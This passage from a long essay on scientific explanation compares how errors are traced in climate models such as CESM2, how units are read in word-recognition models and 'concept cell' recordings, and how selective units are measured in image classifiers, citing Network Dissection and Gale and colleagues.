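The new cloud and aerosol schemes together add 1.5°C. If the modellers change the clouds first, the clouds seem to account for 0.2°C and the aerosols for 1.3°C. If they change the aerosols first, the aerosols seem to account for 0.1°C and the clouds for 1.4°C. Neither order is more correct, because 1.2°C of the increase appears only when both new schemes are present. Shapley values would average the two orders and assign 0.8°C to clouds and 0.7°C to aerosols, but that split is a convention. In a nearly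 decomposable model, the part that depends on both schemes would be close to zero, and the order would hardly matter.

A model's history also makes its errors hard to trace. According to Lenhard and Winsberg, modellers build and test each new parameterization inside the existing model, so its settings suit the components already there. Some additions are kludges, inelegant fixes that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Later components come to depend on earlier ones, including the kludges, which makes the earlier ones hard to remove. Lenhard and Winsberg call this generative entrenchment, a term they take from the philosopher William Wimsatt.

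They conclude that a form of confirmation holism applies to climate models. Confirmation holism is the view in philosophy of science that a failed prediction counts against a whole set of assumptions without showing which one is false. Here the set is the whole model, including its parameter settings and kludges. They also expect different models to keep giving different forecasts, because modellers can't trace the disagreements to particular sub-models and resolve them one by one.

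As evidence, they cite projects in which many research groups run their models under the same conditions and compare the results. Early organizers hoped to attribute each model's strengths and weaknesses to its components. By the third phase of one such project, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, that goal had almost vanished from the proposals.

### Lenhard on tuning and kludging

Lenhard later extended the argument to simulation in general, in the 2016 draft and the version published in 2018. He starts with the settings inside parameterizations. A modeller may need a number that controls how readily air takes up moisture. Computing this number from the behaviour of molecules is impractical, so the modeller picks a value that makes the simulation match known observations, such as average cloud cover in the tropics. The value is therefore right or wrong only in combination with everything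 else that affects tropical clouds. Lenhard says that a typical cloud scheme has more than two dozen such parameters and that most have no clear physical interpretation. By the elementwise standard from the school example, a climate model therefore has readable large parts but many unreadable small ones.

Tuning can also hide mistakes. Every model contains errors and gaps, and adjusting parameters to improve the overall result makes some of them cancel. If one scheme makes clouds too bright and another makes the ground too dark, the planet may absorb the right amount of sunlight. Correcting only the clouds will then make the simulation worse. For the same reason, a new cloud scheme with a better theoretical basis starts at a disadvantage against an old one that has had years of tuning.

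As an example of kludging, Lenhard describes a laboratory he visited where chemical engineers were simulating an absorption column, a tall steel vessel for chemical processing. Their model included commercial software that people in the field knew to be poor, and the engineers couldn't see its code. They changed their own code until the combination gave the expected results in known cases. The changes had no theoretical justification and made sense only alongside that software. Anyone who later replaced the software would have to find and undo them.

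The argument from tuning is the stronger of the two. Lenhard accepts that programmers don't in principle have to kludge, and that regular restructuring can keep code in order. Climate modellers sometimes rewrite large parts of their programs. But as long as some processes are too small to simulate directly, modellers have to choose parameter values to represent them, and often their only guide is how the whole model behaves. Lenhard finds the same pattern in chemical engineering and quantum chemistry, where methods with many adjustable parameters predict well but are hard to explain. He also says that holism comes in degrees, which is easier to defend than the claim that analytic understanding is impossible.

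### The Community Earth System Model runs too hot

Modellers have since had to trace a large error in a leading climate model. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It results from everything in the model that responds to warming, so modellers don't set it directly. It was about 4.1°C in CESM1, the first version of the Community Earth System Model, according to *High Equilibrium and Transient Climate Sensitivity in the Community Earth System Model*, and about 5.3°C in CESM2. Several other major modelling centres also reported increases in their new models.

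In *High Climate Sensitivity in the Community Earth System Model Version 2 (CESM2)*, Gettelman, Hannay and colleagues (2019) reported that the model's climate sensitivity was above the best-estimate range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. They traced the increase over the previous version to cloud feedbacks, in which clouds respond to warming and then strengthen or weaken it. Part of the increase arose while the developers were adjusting the model to reproduce the twentieth-century temperature trend, because changes that made it less sensitive to aerosols also altered the cloud feedbacks. This is the behavior we would expect from a climate model if Lenhard and Winsberg's argument is right. CESM2 also matched observations of the present climate very well, so comparing it with those observations did not reveal the problem.

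A model could match today's climate and still warm too much because of how it represents ice in clouds. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, notes that liquid droplets are smaller and more numerous than ice crystals containing the same amount of water, so liquid clouds reflect more sunlight. As the climate warms, ice in clouds turns to liquid, which brightens the clouds and slows the warming. Once no ice is left, this effect ends. Two models could therefore have equally bright clouds today but warm by different amounts, because one has less ice left to melt.

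Researchers also tested the model against the Last Glacial Maximum, about 20,000 years ago, when the planet was much colder. CESM2 simulated a global cooling of more than 11°C, well beyond what evidence from ancient deposits indicates. To find the cause, Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and Brady (2022), in *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2*, replaced the new cloud schemes one at a time with those from the previous atmosphere model. They attributed the excess cooling to the new schemes for cloud microphysics (how droplets and ice crystals form and grow) and ice nucleation (how the crystals start).

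Zhu and colleagues then examined the microphysics and found an inappropriate limit on the number of ice crystals. They removed the limit and ran the microphysics in shorter time steps. With these changes, the model's climate sensitivity fell to about 4°C, and the model still matched present-day observations well. They concluded that a sensitivity above 5°C is probably unrealistic.

### O'Loughlin's reply

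O'Loughlin, in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, argues that Lenhard and Winsberg's scepticism goes too far because climate scientists regularly find the sources of errors. One of his examples is the development of CESM2 at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. When modellers gave the model new emissions data, it produced the wrong surface temperatures. They ran it nearly 300 times with different configurations and found that the main cause was the components that produce clouds, which respond to aerosols.

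O'Loughlin raises three objections to Lenhard and Winsberg's argument. First, they admit that the comparison projects traced some errors, which is inconsistent with saying that nobody can trace any. Second, they don't make clear what would count as analytic understanding. If a sceptic can always answer that clouds might cause only half of an error, no evidence could show that modellers have this understanding. Third, their examples come from comparisons of many models, but their explanation concerns the complexity of each single model.

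He offers another explanation for the failures in those comparisons. In the 1970s, scientists compared only a few models, often with people in the room who knew them well. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which began in 1989, had 31 participating groups. Their models differed in resolution, parameterizations and tuning, and nobody had arranged for any two to differ in just one respect. Knowledge of how each model worked stayed mostly with the team that built it, so it would be difficult to trace a disagreement between models to its source even if every team understood its own model completely.

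Some researchers in that project did trace an error to one component. In 1995, Peter Gleckler and colleagues studied 15 atmospheric models and calculated how much heat the oceans would have to carry to balance the energy at their surface. In parts of the Southern Hemisphere, the calculated heat flowed north towards the equator when it should have flowed south. The researchers suspected the clouds, because models were already known to differ in how clouds affect the planet's energy. When they replaced the models' cloud effects with observed ones and repeated the calculation, the heat flowed south.

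This test is good evidence about where the error was, but it leaves out the interaction that concerned Lenhard and Winsberg. Gleckler and colleagues made the correction in a calculation after the models had run, so the simulated winds and moisture could not respond to better clouds. O'Loughlin also acknowledges that the study didn't examine how each model represented cloud effects. The study showed that the error came through the clouds, but not what was wrong with any particular cloud scheme.

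The repair of CESM2 answers the original argument better, because it suggests that modellers can sometimes trace an error to a component. Zhu and colleagues changed schemes inside the model while the other components were free to respond, and narrowed the error down to a specific limit that they could criticize on physical grounds. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, count the diagnosis of CESM2's high sensitivity as a case of component-level understanding, the ability to point to a part of a model as the reason it works or fails.

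The claim about how much each part contributes is better supported. Replacing schemes one at a time, as in the first steps of the invented example, shows what each does in the presence of the others, but not how much of an effect comes from a combination of them. The repaired model's better results could also depend partly on errors elsewhere that happen to cancel. O'Loughlin and colleagues accept some of this. They write that properties such as climate sensitivity "may elude explanation" because cloud schemes interact with the rest of the model, and they suggest that scientists may need a further kind of understanding that covers interactions between components.

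In his part of Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker, *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling*, Lenhard suggests that modellers still have a pragmatic understanding, which they get from working with a model until they have a feel for which adjustments produce which behaviour. He compares it to an engineer's skill in tuning a machine. This seems too modest for CESM2, where the researchers also found a reason for the model's behaviour. But it fairly describes much of the work that leads up to a diagnosis, including deciding which of hundreds of possible runs to try.

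### Parts with meanings but without separate contributions

A trained network and a climate model can both produce results that don't divide neatly among their parts, but a climate modeller knows what each large part is supposed to do. The cloud scheme, for example, is supposed to produce clouds, which researchers can compare with real ones. In January 2018, Eos reported, Gettelman flew into supercooled clouds over the Southern Ocean, where water was still liquid below its normal freezing point, to look for something he thought was missing. No comparable observation could show what the activation of a hidden unit in the school network ought to be. A researcher can silence the unit and measure the effect on the predicted grades, but this doesn't show whether the unit was working badly or what should replace it.

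Meaningful parts therefore help modellers find and correct errors even when the result can't be divided into a separate share for each part. Modellers can identify which parts might be causing an error, substitute older versions of them, and use outside evidence to judge which version is better.

Engineers can build a few parts of this kind into a neural network. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe a network by Tom Beucler and colleagues that imitates convection, the vertical movement of warm, moist air. Added layers force its output to conserve energy and water. A network without these layers predicted best in the climate it was trained on, but it badly violated the conservation laws and did worse than the constrained network in a climate 4°C warmer. The added layers explain why the constrained network's output conserves energy, but not how its other units arrive at the amount of heating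 or rain.

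## Word-recognition models and neurons that respond to one person

Climate modellers can say what each large part of their model does, and in some models of reading, psychologists can say what every unit does. A classic example is the interactive activation model, which McClelland and Rumelhart (1981) proposed in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* to explain how people recognize letters. Both sides later used it in a dispute over whether a single neuron in the brain can stand for a word, an object or a person.

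### A model with a unit for every word

People identify a letter more accurately in a word than in a random string. Guessing might explain this, so in 1969 the psychologist Reicher designed a test to rule it out. He briefly showed people a word, a random string or a single letter, covered it with a pattern, and asked which of two letters had been in a certain position. If the display was a word, both choices made a word. After WORK, the choices might be K and D, so knowing English would not help people guess. They were still more accurate with words than with random strings or even single letters.

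McClelland and Rumelhart propose that partly recognized words help people see the letters in them. The bottom layer of their model has units for strokes, such as a diagonal line at the lower right. The next layer has a unit for each letter in each of four positions, and the top layer has a unit for each of 1,179 four-letter words. Each unit excites units that fit with it and inhibits units that conflict with it, so the unit for an initial T excites the unit for *time* and inhibits the unit for *work*. Each word unit inhibits all the others, because only one word can be in one place, and sends excitation back down to the units for its own letters.

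At each step, a unit adds up its incoming excitation, subtracts its incoming inhibition to get a net input, and updates its activation, a:

new a = a − 0.07 × (a − resting level) + effect of the net input

The middle term makes the activation decay. A positive net input is multiplied by (1 − a) and a negative one by (a + 0.2), which keeps the activation between −0.2 and 1.

McClelland and Rumelhart ran the model on the word WORK with part of the last letter missing, so that the remaining strokes fitted both K and R. An active letter unit excites each word that contains it with a weight of 0.07 and inhibits the others with a weight of 0.04. Suppose that early on, the units for W, O and R in the first three positions have an activation of 0.5, and the units for a final K and a final R have 0.3 each. (The weights are from the model, but these activations are invented.)

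| Word | Excitation | Inhibition | Net input from letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *work* | 0.07 × 1.8 = 0.126 | 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.012 | 0.114 |
| *word* | 0.07 × 1.5 = 0.105 | 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024 | 0.081 |
| *weak* | 0.07 × 0.8 = 0.056 | 0.04 × 1.3 = 0.052 | 0.004 |
| *wear* | 0.07 × 0.8 = 0.056 | 0.04 × 1.3 = 0.052 | 0.004 |

The activation of the unit for *work* rises fastest. Word units inhibit each other with a weight of 0.21, so once *work* reaches 0.4, it reduces the input to *word* by 0.084, enough to make that input negative. *Work* also excites the final K with a weight of 0.30 but does not excite the final R. In McClelland and Rumelhart's simulation, K's activation began to exceed R's at about the fourth step, and the unit for *work* eventually reached about 0.8.

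This explanation is compositional in the same sense as an explanation of how the heart works. Each step identifies a part, what it stands for and how it affected another part. For example, the model chose K because the unit for *work* supported it.

Even so, McClelland and Rumelhart found the interactions too complex for simple intuitive or mathematical analysis, so they used simulations to find out how the model behaved. Some of its successes also depend on groups of units. For example, people also see letters more easily in pronounceable non-words such as MAVE. The model has no unit for MAVE, but units for similar words, such as *have*, *save* and *move*, become partly active and together strengthen the units for its letters. The explanation still refers to units with clear meanings, but no single unit produces the effect.

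A model can have readable units and still be wrong. McClelland later acknowledged that this one failed to account for some data that earlier, simpler models had captured easily.

### Models that learn their own codes

In the interactive activation model, the designers chose what every unit would stand for. In parallel distributed processing (PDP) models, which McClelland, Rumelhart and others developed in the 1980s, training determines what the hidden units respond to. *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (Plaut and McClelland, 2010) described the aim as discovering representations instead of stipulating them. The resulting code depends on the task. If similar inputs need similar outputs, training tends to make many units active at once, which helps the network generalize. If similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as with the meanings of *blur* and *blue*, fewer units tend to be active,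 which reduces interference between items.

A PDP model can therefore recognize words without having a unit for any of them. The spelling network that Hinton and colleagues trained typically lost no words when a unit was removed, but the interactive activation model no longer recognizes *time* as a word if someone removes its unit for *time*.

Plaut and McClelland add that a code is localist or distributed only relative to a particular set of things. The letter layer of the interactive activation model is localist for letters but distributed for words, because *time* activates four letter units, each of which is also used for many other words. They also distinguish a network's activity from its knowledge, which is in the weights. Seeing *time* activates several letter units, but the model's knowledge that those letters form a word is only in the connections of one word unit.

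### Recordings from eight patients

A neuron that stood for one thing, as the unit for *time* does, would be what neuroscientists call a grandmother cell, after the standard example of a neuron for one's own grandmother. Most neuroscientists had long rejected the idea when *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported neurons that seemed to respond to one person.

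Their eight patients had epilepsy, and surgeons had implanted electrodes to find out where the seizures began. The researchers used these electrodes to record from the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. In later sessions, they showed an average of about 89 pictures, including several different pictures of whatever had produced a response. Each picture appeared six times for one second.

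Over 21 sessions, the researchers recorded from 993 sources, of which 343 were single neurons and 650 were small groups of neighbouring neurons whose signals they could not separate. They counted a source as responsive if its firing rose more than five standard deviations above its usual level. 132 sources responded to at least one picture, and on average these responded to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures. Fifty-one responded consistently to different pictures of the same thing. Of these, 38 each responded to a particular person, six to a landmark, five to an animal and two to food.

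One neuron responded to all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and hardly at all to the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. One group of neurons responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, and the patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house.

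Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells, and gave three reasons for caution. Some of the recorded units responded to more than one person or object. A session of about half an hour could test only a tiny fraction of what a patient might recognize. And if each neuron responded to only one thing, finding that thing so quickly would be surprising.

A rough calculation shows how strong the third reason is. If a patient can recognize 10,000 people, places and things, and each neuron responds to exactly one of them, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that a set of 94 pictures includes the one a given neuron responds to. Researchers recording from 993 sources should therefore expect about nine to respond, but they found 132. Choosing things that the patient knew well would have improved the odds, but it would have had to improve them fourteenfold to explain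 the result.

According to Plaut and McClelland, a 2008 analysis by Quian Quiroga and three co-authors suggested that each familiar object activates about two in every 1,000 neurons in the medial temporal lobe. The region has about a billion neurons, so about two million would respond to each object. Quian Quiroga's team concluded that each neuron may respond to between 50 and 150 different objects.

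### Bowers's case and the question of toast

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that such findings make localist models biologically plausible. In his view, the important question is how many things a neuron codes for, and it can respond to several while coding for only one. His example is the interactive activation model, in which the word *blur* partly activates the unit for *blue* because the two words share letters, but the unit still stands for *blue*. If he is right, a neuron's weaker responses to other things don't show that its code is distributed.

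Bowers also suggested that the 50 to 150 things might all be pictures of the same person. Plaut and McClelland reply that, in the underlying analysis, a neuron responds to 0.2 per cent or more of distinct stimuli. If one person made up 0.2 per cent of everything a patient could recognize, the patient could recognize only 500 things, which is far too few.

They also complain that Bowers never defines "codes for". They take him to be asking whether the knowledge about a thing lies in the connections of one neuron, but the evidence he cites is about activity. For example, a 1992 study found one neuron among 850 that responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. Without testing many variations of that face, the researchers could not tell whether the neuron responded to the whole face or to a feature that was rare among the 27. A localist could say that the other neurons code for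 faces outside the test, but the selective neuron might respond to some of those faces too.

Bowers interpreted the PDP approach as claiming that each item activates many units and that each unit responds to unrelated things. Plaut and McClelland deny that it makes either claim. They treat the number of active neurons and the relatedness of the things that activate a given neuron as separate scales, and say a learned code can fall anywhere on either. In rodents, for instance, few hippocampal neurons are active at once, yet the same neuron can respond to quite different places in two very similar environments. This answers Bowers but makes the approach hard to test. If it allows every combination of the two, a recording that counts against a particular PDP model is little evidence against the approach itself.

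Plaut and McClelland then ask which things would warrant their own unit. A grandmother seems an easy case, but people also recognize a tulip in a vase or, in Plaut and McClelland's imagined example, the piece of toast Bowers ate on the morning of 28 February 2009. Bowers would have encountered that toast only once, so he could not have recognized it through a unit that had already learned to stand for it.

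A localist could propose a unit for toast in general, just as the unit for *time* covers every printed instance of the word. But toast varies with the bread, the browning and the topping, and however many units the theorist adds for subtypes, they will miss some difference that sometimes matters. The theorist could instead propose a unit for every piece of toast a person has ever seen, all of which help to recognize the next one. But then the knowledge is spread over many units, and the theory is no longer localist. In a distributed code, different kinds of toast can have overlapping patterns, and experience can determine how much they overlap.

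This argument works well against a theory that gives every recognizable thing its own unit. It is less effective against a mixed theory, in which the brain has dedicated neurons for a few familiar people and shared codes for everything else. It also helps explain why the interactive activation model is so tidy. McClelland and Rumelhart took their list of words from a published word count, and spelling determines what counts as the same word. No comparable list exists for everyday objects such as toast.

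### Selectivity, readability and causal role

Much of this disagreement is about which of three tests a neuron has to pass to count as localist, and a neuron can pass one and fail another. The first is selectivity, which is how few of the tested things activate the neuron. The second is readability, or interpretability, which is whether someone can say what the neuron's activity means without looking at other neurons. The third is causal role, which is the neuron's effect on the rest of the system. Researchers can test this by ablation (removing or silencing the neuron).

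| Part | Does it respond to few things? | Can someone read it alone? | What does removing it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit for *time* | Mostly, though similar words partly activate it | Yes | The model loses the word |
| Unit for an initial T | No, it responds to every word that starts with T | Yes | It weakens many words |
| Hidden unit in the spelling network | No | Not in any obvious way | It causes a few more errors on several words |
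| The Jennifer Aniston neuron | Yes, among 87 pictures | Only if the alternatives are limited | Unknown |

Roy classifies units only by whether they have a readable meaning. He counts the unit for an initial T as localist because it always means the same letter, however many words activate it. Plaut and McClelland agree about what the unit does but call its layer distributed relative to words.

Roy supports his view with a 2010 experiment by Cerf and colleagues. Patients looked at two overlaid pictures, and a computer made one of them clearer based on the firing of four neurons, each of which responded most strongly to a different picture. By thinking about the target picture, the patients brought it fully into view in 596 of 864 trials, or 69 per cent. Roy concludes that each neuron's firing had a meaning by itself. But the computer only had to choose between two known pictures. If the neuron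 for Aniston also responds to dozens of other things, its firing could identify her only within the experiment. The experiment also gave the neurons a causal role by connecting them to the display, so it doesn't show what they do in the brain.

Evidence from brain damage suggests that recognition doesn't depend on these neurons. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. The Aniston neuron therefore probably doesn't play the same role as the model's unit for *time*, which the model needs to recognize that word. The researchers suggest that the neurons help to form long-term memories instead.

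### Recordings from 2025 and 2026

Newer recordings support the link with memory. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded from 1,415 neurons and small groups of neurons in 17 patients. Each patient learned a short story built from pictures that had produced responses. Of the neurons and groups, 339 responded to at least one picture. The researchers excluded 25 that responded to more than one, leaving 314, of which 86 also responded to the written name of the pictured item. In the hippocampus and amygdala, these neurons fired more while patients were recalling the item they responded to, before its picture appeared on the screen, so their activity doesn't require the patient to be looking at anything relevant.

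"Exactly one" still means one of the pictures tested. Niediek and colleagues acknowledge that any of the unresponsive neurons might have been selective for something they didn't show.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, argue that such neurons represent concepts and the associations between them. One neuron responded to Jennifer Aniston and to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to other members of the cast. Another responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films. Arruda and Quian Quiroga attribute these combinations to the patients' own experiences. If they are right, researchers might need to know a patient's history to interpret a neuron's firing.

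Other researchers think appearance explains more of the selectivity. In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 patients 500 photographs from 50 categories. In the ventral temporal cortex, which processes visual features, activity varied gradually along dimensions such as natural to artificial. The researchers used this activity to build a map in which similar objects lie close together. Neurons in the medial temporal lobe responded to objects in particular regions of the map. On this account, a neuron will seem to respond to one thing if only one of the tested things falls in its region. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* reports a similar code from recordings of 3,173 neurons.

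Arruda and Quian Quiroga also criticize a 2025 study of faces by Cao and other colleagues that favoured an explanation based on visual features. They argue that many of the responses could be false positives, because the study showed each picture only once and counted activity two standard deviations above the usual level as a response. They add that conceptual relationships among the faces might explain the results just as well as visual features do. Appearance alone also does not easily explain the neuron that responded to Halle Berry's written name. But both sides accept that one of these neurons can respond to several things, so neither account requires a neuron for each person.

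*Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep* examines whether selective neurons hold most of the information about a memory. The study used a neural network to decode what ten patients were recalling from a video. Of 626 neurons and small groups of neurons, 37 responded selectively to one character. Memories of a character were no easier to decode when more of these responded to that character. There were fewer than four per patient on average, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest relationship, but it does not support the idea that selective neurons hold most of the information.

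### When small networks develop selective units

Researchers can test a small network on every pattern in its task, but they can't show a patient everything. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) tested networks with one hidden layer this way in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* Bowers is the psychologist who defended grandmother cells. Each input was a string of 500 ones and zeros from one of ten classes. Every class had its own block of 50 positions that were always one, and a third of the remaining positions, chosen at random, were also one. The standard task had 500 such inputs. The correct output for each class was a pattern over 50 units, half of them on, so no single output unit represented a class.

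Gale and colleagues counted a hidden unit as a local code for a class if its activation was higher for every member of that class than for any input from the other nine classes, or lower for every member, with a gap of more than 0.05. The training did not require such units, but they usually made up 0 to 10 per cent of the hidden layer in networks that classified every input correctly.

The number of selective units depended on the task. Networks developed more of them when each class had fewer examples. They developed fewer when the researchers randomly switched off part of each class's block, and none when about 40 per cent of the block was off. Giving each class its own output unit also greatly reduced the number. Gale and colleagues suggest that a network benefits from having a few local codes, but doesn't need to develop them if the output layer already supplies them.

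They also varied dropout, the random switching-off of units that Freiesleben and colleagues see as an obstacle to readable units.

| Dropout | Networks trained | Average number of selective units | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 | 18.4 | 8–34 |
| 20% | 310 | 16.1 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 260 | 20.7 | 7–41 |
| 70% | 250 | 34.5 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 250 | 73.8 | 0–125 |

In these networks, heavy dropout had the opposite effect. Gale and colleagues explain that with 20 per cent dropout, a fully distributed code loses a fifth of its information every time, while a code that uses one unit is unaffected four times out of five. Several copies of the same unit give further protection. But the average hardly changed at dropout rates of 20 to 50 per cent, the usual range, so the result may matter little for ordinary training.

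The experiment refutes the general assumption that trained networks never develop readable units. It is less of a problem for Plaut and McClelland, who had already said that the code depends on the task. This task made selective units unusually easy to learn, because each class had a fixed block of inputs that a single hidden unit could detect. Gale and colleagues also classed units as selective based on their responses, which doesn't show how much the networks relied on them.

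They expect to find local codes in the middle and higher layers of deep networks, where a layer's inputs already share features within each class. They expect few in the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier, because its output layer has one unit per class.

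## Single units in image classifiers and a sentiment predictor

Gale, Martin and Bowers found selective units in networks with one hidden layer and expected deeper networks to have them too. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups looked for such units in large image classifiers, and one group came across a striking example in a network that predicted the text of product reviews. These networks are small by today's standards, so the results don't show what single units do in the largest current models. But the groups disagreed about what they had found, mostly because they used different tests, a problem that can arise with any network.

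Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes two conditions that a part of a model must meet to represent a concept. The first, coactivation, is that the part is active when the input contains an instance of the concept. The second, functional role, is that removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. A unit for cats would have to be active when the picture contains a cat, and the network would have to get worse at recognizing cats without that unit.

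Read literally, the coactivation criterion is too easy to satisfy, because a unit that is always active is active for every cat. A useful test must also measure how often the unit is active when there is no cat. The functional role criterion is ambiguous, because removing a unit and changing its value are different experiments and can give different results.

### Matching units to labelled regions

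The image classifiers in this research are convolutional networks. Each unit applies the same weights at every position in an image, so it produces a map of activations instead of a single number. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used these maps to test for coactivation automatically. They assembled a large set of images already labelled, in most cases pixel by pixel, with colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, and compared every unit with 1,197 of these concepts.

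For each unit, they chose a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5 per cent of positions across all the images. They enlarged the map to the size of the image, kept the region above the threshold and compared it with the region that carried a concept's label. The score is called intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in at least one of them

Both counts are totals over the whole set of images. Suppose a unit's active regions add up to 1,000 pixels, the regions labelled "lamp" also add up to 1,000, and 400 pixels are in both. Then 1,600 pixels are in at least one region, and the score is 400/1,600, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04. With regions of this size, an overlap of 77 pixels would be enough. If a unit scored above 0.04 for several concepts, they labelled it with the highest-scoring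 one.

They also asked people to check the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, people had found 194 of 256 units interpretable. Raters accepted the automatic label for 71 per cent of these units and a label written by a person for 91 per cent. Units in the lower layers mostly matched colours and textures, while the last convolutional layer had more units that matched objects and parts. Some networks trained only to classify scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, still had units that matched objects in those scenes.

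### Mixing the units

Bau and colleagues then tested whether there was anything special about single units. Imagine a layer with a lamp unit, whose activation is a, and a bed unit, whose activation is b. An engineer could replace them with two mixed units:

(a + b) / √2 and (a − b) / √2

Each mixed unit responds to both lamps and beds, so neither is easy to interpret. But no information is lost, because adding the two units and dividing by √2 recovers a. This kind of mixing is called a rotation.

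Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation, Q, to all 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classified scenes. If f(x) is the layer's original output and g is the rest of the network, then

g(f(x)) = g(Qᵀ · Q f(x))

because Qᵀ reverses Q. The accuracy therefore stays exactly the same by construction. The number of different concepts with a detector, however, fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations caused smaller falls.

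The rotation changed the count, which is evidence against an earlier study's report that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. Units are therefore better candidates for the network's natural parts than random combinations. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the work, also concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than chance. But the experiment doesn't show that units are the best candidates, because a carefully chosen combination might match a concept better than any single unit. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that concepts often line up with several units together.

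The rotated network also makes the same predictions with a fifth of the detectors, so accuracy doesn't require concepts to line up with units. Batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales a layer's activations, also greatly reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy was 50.5 per cent with it and 50.0 per cent without it.

Freiesleben finds the scores themselves unimpressive. The threshold of 0.04 is low, Bau and colleagues don't justify it, and even their best examples reach only about 0.30. In ResNet, the type of network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass and about three quarters of the concepts have no matching unit. Other concepts have many matching units, up to 37 for "airplane".

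The low scores are partly a result of the method. Each unit's active region covers about 0.5 per cent of positions, so if a concept covers 5 per cent of the pixels, a unit that responded to nothing else could score only about 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not how the networks rank. Even so, a small overlap can't show whether a unit responds to airplanes or to something that often appears with them. The method also doesn't test the units' functional role, because it only observes them.

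### A unit for cats, cars and bees

Chris Olah and colleagues studied individual units by keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting an image until it activated the unit as strongly as possible. Freiesleben recounts that they did this three times for one unit, with slightly different starting points and goals. One image seemed to show cat heads, another the fronts of cars and the third the bodies of bees. Olah and colleagues call such a unit polysemantic. One proposed explanation is that networks represent more concepts in a layer than it has units.

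If this interpretation is right, the unit coactivates with cats, but its activity alone doesn't show that the picture contains a cat. Freiesleben doubts that the images establish even the coactivation. They depend heavily on the settings, and people who expect to find familiar concepts in strange pictures are likely to find them. The images also don't show whether the classifier would get worse at recognizing cats without the unit.

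In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) measured how often people agree about such images. They generated 100 images for each of 3,299 units in an AlexNet that classified objects. At least five volunteers looked at each set and said whether the images had an object, an animal or a place in common.

| Layer | Units for which at least 80 per cent of people said yes |
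|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 4.3% |
| Next hidden layer | 3.1% |
| Output layer, with one unit per category | 59.3% |

The volunteers were told to say no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. The low figures therefore show that few hidden units clearly represent an object, but some of the others may still be interpretable as detectors of a texture or shape.

### How selective is a butterfly unit?

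Gale and colleagues also compared several measures of selectivity on the same network. They used the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly and sampled more than 5,000 units from its last three hidden layers. One unit seemed to be a detector for Monarch butterflies.

| Question about the unit | Result |
|---|---|
| How many of the 60 images that activate it most are Monarchs? | 59, or 98% |
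| How many of the 1,241 Monarchs are among those 60 images? | 59, or 5% |
| How many Monarchs don't activate it at all? | 72, or 6% |

An earlier study called a unit an object detector if more than 75 per cent of its top images showed the same thing. The butterfly unit easily meets that standard, which is based only on the unit's top images and leaves out the other 1,182 butterflies.

A measure based on averages can also mislead. It compares a unit's mean activation for one class, μ₁, with its mean for everything else, μ₂:

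selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

A unit can have a selectivity of 0.9 for butterflies even if it responds to only one butterfly in ten. If its activation is 190 for that one, zero for the other nine, and 1 on average for all other images, the two means are 19 and 1, and its selectivity is 18/20. In AlexNet's last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues sampled scored above 0.9 on this measure, but only 14 did on the measure based on the top 60 images.

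Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best separated butterflies from other images. Nearly all the images above it were of something else, partly because only about one image in 580 showed a butterfly. If 5 per cent of the other images passed the threshold, there would be about 36,000 of them, compared with at most 1,241 butterflies. The unit does carry information about butterflies, but its activity is poor evidence that a given picture contains one.

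None of the sampled units was more active for every member of a class than for all other images. The closest was another Monarch unit, but only 8 per cent of the Monarch butterflies activated it more than every image outside the class did. This result counts against the researchers' earlier prediction. They suggest that a network may need such selective units only when it has to hold several items in memory at once, as in some networks that recalled lists of words. Those networks were also far smaller than AlexNet, so size could explain the difference instead.

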